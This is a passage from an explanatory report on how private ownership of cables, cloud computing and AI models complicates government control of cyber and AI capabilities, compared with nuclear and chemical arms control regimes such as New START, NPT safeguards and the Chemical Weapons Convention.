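# Private technology companies and the control of cyber and AI capabilities

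## Why private companies hold cyber and AI capabilities

Controlling cyber and AI capabilities means trying to limit who may build, hold or use tools such as software that breaks into computer networks, or AI models that can find the flaws such software exploits. A capability is what a tool, model or organisation is able to do, regardless of how anyone uses it. Governments have long experience of limiting dangerous technology, much of it from nuclear arms control, in which states negotiated over weapons they owned. Private companies hold most cyber and AI capabilities, so a government that wants to limit one usually has to influence a company or act through it. Researchers disagree about how much of the arms control approach still works under these conditions.

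### Who owns the layers of cyberspace

Cyberspace consists of the cables, satellites, data centres, software and services through which data moves. Submarine cables carry more than 99 per cent of the data that travels between continents. Stronge (2025), in *Securing Global Communications*, counted 596 cable systems in service. Stronge, head of research at the telecommunications data firm TeleGeography, told the US Congress that private entities generally build, own and maintain the cables and that direct public investment is rare. However, Sherman (2021), in *Cyber defense across the ocean floor*, described the owners as combinations of private and state-owned entities.

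Telephone companies used to build submarine cables together and share the capacity. By 2025, content, cloud and AI companies accounted for 75 per cent of the international capacity in use, according to *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026). *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) lists more than 60 cables in which Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon has invested, up from 20 in 2017. *Building Tomorrow's Internet* (Brodsky, 2026) explains that companies make these investments because, once their traffic on a route grows large enough, they would rather get capacity at cost from a new cable than keep leasing it from someone else.

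Elon Musk's company SpaceX operates most active satellites through its internet service, Starlink. *Satellite statistics* (McDowell, 2026) listed 16,810 active satellites on 17 September 2026, of which 11,114, or 66 per cent, belonged to Starlink. Starlink's share by mass was lower, at about 54 per cent. Neither figure measures importance very well, because governments own many of the navigation and spy satellites, and because satellites can back up undersea cables but cannot replace them, since satellite capacity costs 2,800 times as much according to Stronge.

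Cloud companies rent out computing power in their data centres, and many businesses and government departments now run on it. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon held 26 per cent of the $168 billion world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. The largest Chinese provider, Alibaba, had 4 per cent.

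A few companies have supplied most operating systems, the software that runs a computer or phone, for much longer. Microsoft's Windows runs most office computers, and Google's Android and Apple's iOS run nearly all phones. Linux, which runs most servers, is the exception, because volunteers and many companies write it jointly and nobody owns it outright. Microsoft, Google and specialist firms also monitor the security of these systems by collecting reports of suspicious activity from their customers' machines and looking for patterns across them.

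AI models are the newest layer, and companies make almost all of the notable ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies made 87 and universities working alone made one. The list is hand-picked and incomplete, but the margin is wide. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and no government agency is among the twenty organisations that released the most.

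Cost explains a good deal of this. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes an enormous quantity of specialised chips to train, and few organisations have them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, in Epoch AI's estimate, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of what they used. Anthropic's came from Google and Amazon. (The line between landlord and tenant has since blurred a little: Haranas lists Anthropic among the ten largest cloud providers.)

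A government's access to one AI model can depend on several companies. The developer has the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with those and enough computing power can run it. A cloud company may own the chips it runs on. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The developer or the cloud company could interrupt the service, but TSMC could only withhold future chips, since those already delivered would keep running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a rule addressed only to the best-known developers would miss a lot of it.

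### What the owners can see and switch off

A company that runs a system can see what happens on it. A cloud company can notice that one customer's servers are attacking another's, and an AI developer can read the requests people send to its model, subject to its own privacy terms. A government generally has to ask for such information, buy it, get a court order or spy. The Record's *A hard truth in Munich* reports that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said at a conference that companies see things governments do not, in some cases because intelligence agencies have no legal authority to collect the same information.

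A common example is the Russian intrusion into US agencies and companies in 2020. Bremmer's *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* credits Microsoft with finding the intruders and cutting them off before any government agency did. Most accounts credit FireEye, a security company, with the discovery, but the argument still holds because a private company noticed first either way.

Owners can also cut off access to their technology. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that some of the rioters had used, without any government ordering them to. An operating system vendor has a milder form of this power, since it can send a fix for a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) to every machine that accepts its updates. With AI, the power depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that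 keeps the weights to itself (a closed model) can refuse customers, filter requests or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall those copies.

Governments still have intelligence services that collect information no company could lawfully collect, and several have cut off the internet across their own territory by ordering the carriers they license to shut it down. But they mostly lack the fine control that comes with running the system, which lets a company block one customer or one kind of request without affecting the rest.

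### How law reaches a company

Treaties are agreements between states. Companies cannot ratify them and, with few exceptions, are not bound by them. Before a treaty rule can apply to a company, a state that has accepted the treaty has to pass a law, assign an agency to enforce it and penalise companies that disobey. A set of international rules that binds only states is called a state-centred regime. It depends heavily on each company's home state, the state whose law governs the company most directly, which is usually where the company has its headquarters.

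An old example is an 1884 treaty on submarine telegraph cables, which required its parties to make breaking a cable a punishable offence but left the punishments to national statutes. Stronge complained to Congress that the American penalties still date from that treaty and are far too small. A shipowner whose anchor cuts a cable today is liable under the national statute, however many states have signed the treaty, and the fine stays the same until the legislature raises it.

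People often say that states cannot regulate cyber or AI capabilities directly. They may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

They may mean that a government has no legal authority, either because no statute lets it demand the information or stop the sale, or because its constitution forbids the order it wants to give. Nakasone's remark about intelligence agencies describes such a gap. A legislature can pass the missing statute, but a constitution is much harder to change.

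Even with a law in place, a government may lack the technical means to enforce it. Officials may be unable to tell whether a company is obeying the law, or may need the company's engineers to carry out the limit. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models, or how much data and time went into training them. A law could compel disclosure, but the government would need staff and equipment to check the answers. Enforcement is even harder for a model with published weights, because after publication the developer cannot enforce a limit either.

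Or they may mean that a government has no jurisdiction over a foreign firm. Dag Baehr, vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was referring to this when he said in Munich that most of the technology is American-owned "whether I like it or not." Whatever laws Germany passes, it cannot give orders to an engineer in Seattle. A government in this position can act only indirectly. The European Union sets conditions for companies that want European users. The United States uses export controls, laws that require a licence before listed goods or technology go abroad. It also presses its allies, and according to Stronge, American pressure has kept the Chinese cable-builder HMN Tech largely confined to East Asia and Africa. These methods suit governments that have a large market or control something scarce, and most governments have neither.

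Much confusion comes from treating the three as the same thing. For example, Germany cannot command Microsoft, but that is not evidence that the United States cannot. Similarly, a regulator that has never asked for a company's record does not know whether it would understand the record.

### Why a company resists a limit, or wants one

The most obvious reason for companies to resist limits on who may buy computing power or AI services is that such limits would reduce their revenue. Spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was 55 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Google's cloud revenue had doubled.

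Competition also gives companies a reason not to withdraw a tool. If competitors keep selling a similar one, the company loses customers and the capability remains available. The strength of this argument depends on whether competitors really have an equivalent, which outsiders often cannot check. If they are a year behind, withdrawing the tool keeps the capability off the market for a year.

The problem is worse for a company that sells worldwide, because its home state can forbid a sale that a competitor in another country remains free to make. Each time a government orders a company to cut off a customer, foreign buyers also have another reason to want a supplier in their own country. European officials already speak of "digital sovereignty", meaning domestic control of data and infrastructure.

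Software that finds vulnerabilities is also dual-use, meaning that it serves peaceful or defensive purposes as well as hostile ones. A hospital's security staff need to know about a flaw just as an attacker does, and a limit that keeps the tool from both may leave the hospital worse off, particularly if the attacker has another source. Finally, a company may object on principle. Its managers or engineers may believe that they should decide about a certain use themselves, or that customers have a right to privacy that no government should override.

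Companies also ask for limits, but they commonly want them on other people's conduct and want fewer on their own. The cable industry is an example. Stronge testified in favour of heavier penalties for people who damage cables, a single federal office to handle permits, and diplomatic help with repairs in foreign waters. He opposed a rule that only US-flagged ships may do the repairs.

A company may also welcome limits on its own conduct. If a rule binds every competitor, being careful no longer puts a company at a disadvantage. One national law costs less to follow than a different law in each state or province. Regulation may also protect an established company, which can afford compliance staff that a new entrant cannot. Government is a large customer, and a supplier with a reputation for recklessness may lose its contracts. Some of the people who build a dangerous tool are sincerely afraid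 of it. Sincere fear and commercial advantage are often reasons to support the same policy, so a company's public support for a rule reveals little about its motives. Its behaviour after the rule becomes expensive is better evidence.

### The technopolar thesis and its critics

How much all this ownership amounts to is a dispute in international relations. In 2021 Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* called "The Technopolar Moment". States had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly four hundred years, he argued, and a handful of technology companies now rivalled them. The companies hold a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they created it, design its rules and supply services on which governments themselves depend. Earlier giants such as the East India Company, in Bremmer's telling, operated in physical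 space and through governments. (The contrast is shaky. The East India Company had its own army and collected taxes in Bengal, and no technology company has come near that.)

Bremmer divided the companies into three groups: globalists, who want states to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere; nationalists, who serve the aims of their home state; and "techno-utopians", usually led by a charismatic founder, who expect to outgrow the nation-state. He conceded that states still have power over the companies, because their servers, money and staff are in places that states control, and that whether states use it is partly a matter of choice.

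Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, built his reply on that concession in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, which reviewed the news of 2022. China's government had blocked the sale of TikTok to an American buyer and, according to an insider, would have preferred to see the company shut down. The US Commerce Department had restricted sales of advanced chips to China against the interests of Apple and Intel. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and promptly had to accept that European rules applied to him. Marxists speak of the state's structural dependence on capital, but Drezner thinks capital depends at least as much on the state. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* similarly notes that governments can break up technology companies, something no technology company has yet done to a government. Drezner allows that companies have some independent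 effect. But he points out that scholars fifty years ago made similar claims about multinational corporations transforming world politics, and that decades of research followed on why this had not happened.

Drezner is more convincing about who wins a prolonged contest. But apart from Musk's need for Saudi money, Drezner's examples come from China, the United States and the European Union, the three powers best placed to win one. They give a country of ten million people with no chip industry little reason to expect the same result. Bremmer and Drezner also consider different timescales, and a company can control what happens during a crisis but later lose the dispute over the law. Bremmer's cases are decisions that companies made within days, during a riot or an intrusion, while Drezner's are rules that took governments months or years.

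Bremmer has since changed his account. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, his summary of a second *Foreign Affairs* essay in May 2025, still claims that companies act with state-like power, citing Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack. But it no longer treats companies and governments as opposing camps. It argues that advanced AI cannot grow without state support, so companies have moved closer to Washington, and some founders who once hoped to escape the state now hope to run it. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024 and then received wide authority inside the federal government. In China, the companies serve the Communist Party. Bremmer worried in 2025 about the fusion of corporate and state power in either country.

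That is closer to what some academic specialists had already been arguing. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, describe public and private power as entangled, with cooperation and conflict going on at once, and do not expect companies to replace states. A government may seek both sovereignty *over* AI, by regulating the companies, and sovereignty *through* AI, by using what they sell. For instance, India's government has said that it must have its own "sovereign AI", while the American chip company Nvidia advertises its products as the way to get it. Srivastava and Bullock also distinguish between forms of corporate power. Lobbying is instrumental power, structural power comes from occupying a position that others cannot do without, and discursive power comes from shaping what people want and regard as normal. All of these can obstruct a limit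 on a capability at once, when the company that lobbies against the limit also hosts the regulator's files and has persuaded the public that its product is indispensable.

This disagreement matters for arms control. If companies are sovereign in digital space, an agreement that leaves them out will fail. Bremmer went on to propose international institutions for AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. If Drezner is right, an agreement among the few home states that matter could work much as older treaties did, with each state applying it to companies through national law. Fusion could make arms control harder, because the one government with the power to limit a company may share the company's reasons for avoiding limits.

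Which of these descriptions fits will vary from one capability to another, and it turns on four questions:

1. **Who holds the capability?** The answer may be several companies at once, or, after a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who kept a copy.
2. **Who can limit it?** Candidates include the company itself, a supplier of chips or cloud services, the home state and a foreign government with a large enough market.
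3. **Do the companies accept the limit?** They may welcome it, obey while contesting it in court, lobby to weaken it or refuse.
4. **Does the limit reach beyond one country?** A limit that stops at a border may only move the capability to the other side of it.

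## Nuclear arms control: weapons owned by states

Every nuclear warhead in the world belongs to a government, so a government that accepts a limit on warheads can apply it to its own property. The United States chose government ownership within a year of bombing Hiroshima.

### State ownership and the Baruch Plan

Companies did much of the work on the first atomic bombs. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran one of the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Both were contractors to the US Army, which owned the plants and everything they produced. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made government ownership permanent. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and of almost every plant able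 to make it. It also banned patents on atomic weapons. Companies kept working for the Commission and could lobby for bigger programmes. But they owned no bombs and had no other customer for them, so a president could negotiate limits on the weapons without their consent.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, would have taken ownership away from governments too. An earlier American report had concluded that inspection alone would never be enough if rival states owned the nuclear plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, therefore proposed giving an international authority a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would hand over its bombs only after the controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, would have to open its territory and give up its programme first. Andrei Gromyko,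 the Soviet representative, wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before any controls began, and rejected the plan.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Those that discuss the Baruch Plan mostly treat it as a warning. They attribute its failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. One argues that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and that countries behind in AI would see a similar scheme the same way.

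### How a treaty reaches a private plant

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was much less ambitious. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and nearly all the others have since promised never to make any. According to one explanation Hatz reports, this became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further.

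By then the American government no longer had a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel. Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that a reactor produces plutonium as it runs, and that centrifuges used to enrich uranium for fuel can be rearranged to enrich it for a bomb. The treaty therefore had to cover private plants, although only states could join it.

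The uranium conversion plant at Port Hope in Ontario is an example. It belongs to Cameco, a company whose shares trade in Toronto and New York. The duty to account for its uranium reaches the plant in these steps:

1. Article III of the NPT requires Canada, as a state without nuclear weapons, to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material on its territory, whoever owns it. Safeguards are the checks that show nobody has diverted the material to weapons.
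2. Canada has an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that does the checking. The agreement obliges Canada to keep a national system of accounts.
3. Canadian law forbids anyone to run such a plant without a licence from the national nuclear regulator, and the licence makes safeguards a condition.
4. Cameco measures its uranium, records each movement, reports to the regulator and lets inspectors in.
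5. Canada reports the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the plant to compare them with what is there.
6. If the figures disagree, the IAEA asks Canada for an explanation. Its board can take an unresolved case to the UN Security Council, but only Canada can fine Cameco or revoke its licence.

The inspectors' methods are mostly simple. They count containers, tip them to feel whether they are full, measure radiation, take samples for a laboratory, and leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Baker found that these methods worked much better at declared plants than at secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, governments strengthened the system with an additional agreement, which many states have accepted, that allows inspectors into nearly any location in a country. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger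 system, but it has faced only a few serious attempts at cheating, and a successful one might still be unknown.

The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt from compulsory safeguards, though each has volunteered some of its civilian plants. Two of the five are the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Proposals for an atomic agency for AI therefore ask both countries to accept something that the original agency never required of their own nuclear industries. (They have accepted compulsory inspections of private chemical plants, under the Chemical Weapons Convention.)

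The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited the two countries' own weapons. Each side used its own satellites to check compliance with the 1972 agreements. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles added on-site inspections, which covered at least one private company. Soviet monitors moved to Magna, Utah, to watch the gates of a rocket-motor plant owned by the Hercules company, while Americans monitored a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Up to thirty people at each site checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

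### New START in numbers

The last of these treaties was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. Article II allowed each side 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. The third limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty silos that it could fill in a crisis.

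A warhead on a missile counted as one warhead. A bomber also counted as one, although it can carry sixteen to twenty weapons, because neither side normally keeps weapons on its bombers and an inspector would have found nothing to count. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, gives the planned American force as up to 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers. That uses the whole allowance of 700, and the warhead limit then works out like this:

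| | Number deployed | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, one warhead each | 400 | 400 |
| Bombers, one each by convention | 60 | 60 |
| Submarine missiles | 240 | 1,090 (what remains of 1,550) |
| **Total** | **700** | **1,550** |

Under New START, the submarine missiles could carry an average of four or five warheads each, though each has room for eight. Filling them all would have put 1,920 warheads on submarines alone. Actual loadings were close to the four-or-five average. In March 2022 the United States declared 1,515 warheads, of which about 1,068 were on submarines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance*. The declared total also included 45 of what the Federation calls "fake" bomber weapons, which existed only because of the counting rule.

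So that the figures could be checked, each side gave the other a list of how many warheads were on each missile. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *New START at a Glance*, the treaty allowed eighteen short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On those visits, inspectors could choose one missile and have its nose cone removed. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the number had to be visible. If a country had secretly put an extra warhead on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and twenty would have had an 88 per cent chance.

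Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sharing data, though it said it would keep to the limits. Its last declared total was 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Without inspections, the U.S. State Department (2025) could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit during 2024. American officials saw no large build-up, but they thought Russia might have gone slightly over for part of the year. Satellites evidently allowed them to rule out hundreds of extra warheads, but not a small number.

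New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally answered it. NTI's *The End of New START* records that Trump told *The New York Times* in January, "if it expires, it expires". American officials wanted a new treaty that would include China and shorter-range weapons. RFE/RL reported that Christopher Yeaw of the State Department counted six categories of weapon, the long-range and shorter-range weapons of the United States, Russia and China, and complained that New START covered only two.

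There was no such treaty by December 2026. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable. Daryl Kimball, the Association's director, called the outcome "woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, which was a hopeful sign.

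The American and Russian arsenals could now nearly double if each side filled its missiles and bombers to capacity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Federation thinks a full build-up is very unlikely, partly because it would be slow. Each American submarine would have to return to port to load more warheads.

No company had any part in this breakdown. The two governments owned every weapon the treaty covered and knew how to count them. State ownership made the limits practical but gave neither government a reason to keep them.

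### Counting model weights

New START depended on a warhead being in only one place at a time, and on new warheads requiring a specialised plant and scarce material. Neither is true of a file of model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can transfer it in about thirteen minutes. If a treaty allowed each side a hundred copies, an inspector who found a hundred in a data centre could not rule out more copies elsewhere.

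Identifying the copies would be hard too. Under New START, each missile had a serial number. The closest equivalent for a file is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But a tiny change to one weight produces a completely different hash and leaves the model just as capable. A government also could not prove that it had deleted its last copy.

Nuclear negotiators had a milder version of this problem, because warheads in storage are fairly small and easy to hide. New START left those out and counted the warheads on missiles, since missiles, silos and submarines are large and hard to conceal. Many researchers want to take a similar approach to AI by counting specialised chips. Baker suggests that states could declare where their chips are, let inspectors check, and use mechanisms built into the chips to verify rules about training. Baker roughly estimates that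 the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The main condition is that engineers first find a secure way to check what a chip has done without exposing the owner's data.

Chips differ from uranium, however, in that they are not used up. Each new bomb needs several more kilograms of uranium or plutonium, so controlling the material limits the number of bombs. The chips used to train one model can be used again, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Counting chips could help to limit who trains the next frontier model, but it would reveal little about who has copies of existing models. Hatz notes that even the leading advocates of controlling computing power concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that published weights have no direct nuclear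 parallel.

### Kissinger and Allison's three differences

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, gave the best-known version of the contrast. They argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies are developing it, it is digital, and it is advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations. They still thought nuclear history was the best guide available, and wanted the American and Chinese presidents to begin talks at once.

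Companies still had a wide lead in AI development in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's list of notable models. But private ownership does not by itself put a technology beyond the reach of a treaty. Cameco's uranium at Port Hope is under international safeguards because Canada can give the company orders. The United States can also give orders to its AI companies, as it did in June 2026 when it took two models offline.

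Private ownership was easier to manage in the nuclear industry for two other reasons. First, the American government owned everything before it let companies in, on its own terms. AI companies built their industry before there was any regulator, so a government that wants similar powers has to impose them on established businesses. Second, Cameco gives up no revenue by promising not to make bombs, because it has no lawful market for them. To make a similar promise, a company whose model is good at finding software vulnerabilities would have to give up a product that hospitals and banks want to buy. Kissinger and Allison worried that private developers would give too little weight to national interests, and this conflict between revenue and security is a more specific reason to expect that.

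Kissinger and Allison wrote that AI's major advances happen in people's minds and that its essence is conceptual. The point about AI being digital applies to weights but much less to training, because a frontier model needs huge data centres full of specialised chips, and outsiders such as Epoch AI can already make rough estimates of who owns them. Kissinger and Allison's description of nuclear weapons as countable objects is also slightly oversimplified, because inspectors missed secret plants and New START left out stored warheads.

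The record since 2023 supports the paper's argument about speed. No treaty limits the capabilities of AI models, and GPT-4, the paper's example, is now several generations old. Nuclear timetables look far too slow for AI. The New START limits took full effect in February 2018, nearly eight years after the treaty was signed. On that schedule, an AI treaty signed on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT would take full effect in September 2030.

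But much of that time was for dismantling missiles and converting submarines, which an AI agreement might not need. The talks themselves took about a year. Governments have moved faster when they wanted to. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere after less than two weeks in Moscow, although they were building on years of failed talks. A treaty can also provide for technology that does not exist yet. New START had a standing commission where either side could raise concerns about a new kind of weapon.

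### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

The contrast between state-owned bombs and privately owned AI also leaves out the companies that helped nuclear weapons spread. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Khan took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, whose weapons programme bought many of its parts from European firms. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

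The network resembled a commercial supply chain. For the Libyan order, a businessman in Dubai arranged for a Malaysian engineering company to make centrifuge parts, which the company said it had believed were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in South Africa and Turkey did other parts of the work. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying the Malaysian parts to Libya. Malaysian police found that the company had broken no law, and Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive law on such exports until 2010.

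Swiss investigators later found nuclear weapon designs in electronic form on computers belonging to a family of engineers in the network. In 2008 the Swiss government announced that it had destroyed the files, but nobody could be certain that these were the only copies. Such designs are as easy to copy as model weights, though building a weapon from them still requires uranium or plutonium.

The UN Security Council responded to this kind of trade in April 2004, six months after the ship was seized, with Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid private individuals and companies to make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for sensitive materials, guard them and control their export. Because the Council acted under its power to bind all UN members, these duties applied immediately and without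 ratification, including to India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the NPT.

Resolution 1540 therefore weakens the claims that rules made by states cannot deal with private actors and that such rules must take years. It still works through states, since a company can break only the national law that the resolution calls for. Enforcement depends on governments whose resources differ widely, and the committee overseeing the resolution cannot punish anyone. Copying it for AI would be difficult because the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and because AI models are lawful products that many people use, whereas few governments openly defend private sales of nuclear weapons.

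### What researchers conclude about the analogy

Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even though the technologies differ so much. Nuclear history has given researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between powerful states, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that governments once seriously considered very ambitious plans. The writers Hatz reviewed are more doubtful about institutions. Many say that no single existing body would suit AI, and they point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. They are most hopeful about domestic safety regulation, where a government licenses and inspects companies under its own law. Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so writers who think the comparison is a waste of time are probably under-represented.

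Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. They emphasize that nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military uses and that AI has none, since a model that helps to design drugs could also help to design a nerve agent. They overstate how sharp the nuclear line is. They describe reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, as having no peaceful purpose, yet France does it for its power stations, and Baker's example of the rearranged centrifuges shows how little may separate a fuel plant from a bomb plant. But they are right that inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is peaceful.

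Klyman and Piliero agree with Baker that governments can control access to the chips needed to train AI models. They are much more pessimistic about control after training, because a published model is almost impossible to contain and its safety training is cheap to remove. Baker's proposal mainly concerns the period before a model exists, so both views could be right.

For the later period, Klyman and Piliero would limit how states use AI, not the capability itself. They cite the 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, even when they act on their own. If a similar rule covered AI, the United States would be responsible to other countries for harm done by an American model, which would give it a reason to supervise the developer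 in advance.

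## The Chemical Weapons Convention: private industry under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest precedent among arms control treaties for private firms accepting limits that states have negotiated. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member states. Inspectors from the treaty's agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visit about two hundred commercial plants a year. Large American chemical companies lobbied for the treaty.

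Governments owned the chemical weapons, as they did the nuclear ones. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and they had destroyed all of them by July 2023. But companies owned most of the factories that could make more. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, and a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas. The negotiators therefore needed a way to monitor the chemical industry without shutting it down.

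### The schedules of chemicals

The treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, even if it appears on no list. The rule therefore covers poisons that the negotiators never thought of. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, had been killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin that the treaty does not list. The OPCW's director-general replied that using it to kill still counted as using a chemical weapon.

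Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a fourth category for plants that make other organic chemicals. The thresholds below come mainly from Senator Joe Biden's account in *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing. The plant numbers are from the OPCW (2025).

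| Category | Yearly amount that a plant must report | Plants open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and their immediate ingredients, with little or no commercial use (sarin) | Almost any | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use (thiodiglycol) | 1 tonne for most | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with wide commercial use (phosgene, for plastics) | 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
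| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,441 | 137 |
| **Total** | | **5,072** | **200** |

The convention limits quantities only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. Companies may make any amount of the others for peaceful purposes, provided that they report it. The last category, plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, is by far the largest because a plant that makes pesticides may have equipment that could also make nerve agents. Oil refineries, explosives makers and plastics makers are exempt.

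### From the treaty to the factory

Article VII requires every member state to pass laws that apply the treaty. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, British companies and universities that handle certain toxic chemicals must report on them to the government and admit OPCW inspectors. Making or keeping the most toxic ones requires a licence. About 350 organisations report each year. Australia has a similar law, which also provides for its own inspectors (Australian Government, 1994).

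Each government combines its companies' reports into an annual declaration to the OPCW, which chooses plants to visit and gives the government short notice. The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They rarely take samples for analysis, and did so on six of the 200 visits in 2024. None of the 200 visits left the OPCW uncertain whether a plant was complying. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three plants turned out to be on the list by mistake.

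The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic but only 80 in 2021. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias reported 200 inspections in 39 countries in 2025, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. He warned that travel costs and worsening security might make the 2026 target impossible to meet. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would reach a typical Schedule 2 plant every five or six years, but a plant in the last category, "other chemical production facilities", only about every 32 years.

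A quarter of the states that declared their past activities for 2023 did so late. Of the 807 international transfers large enough to report, 567 showed discrepancies between the states' declarations. Most of these are probably clerical, since countries count and date shipments differently, but a real diversion would be hard to spot among so many discrepancies.

### How the industry helped to write the rules

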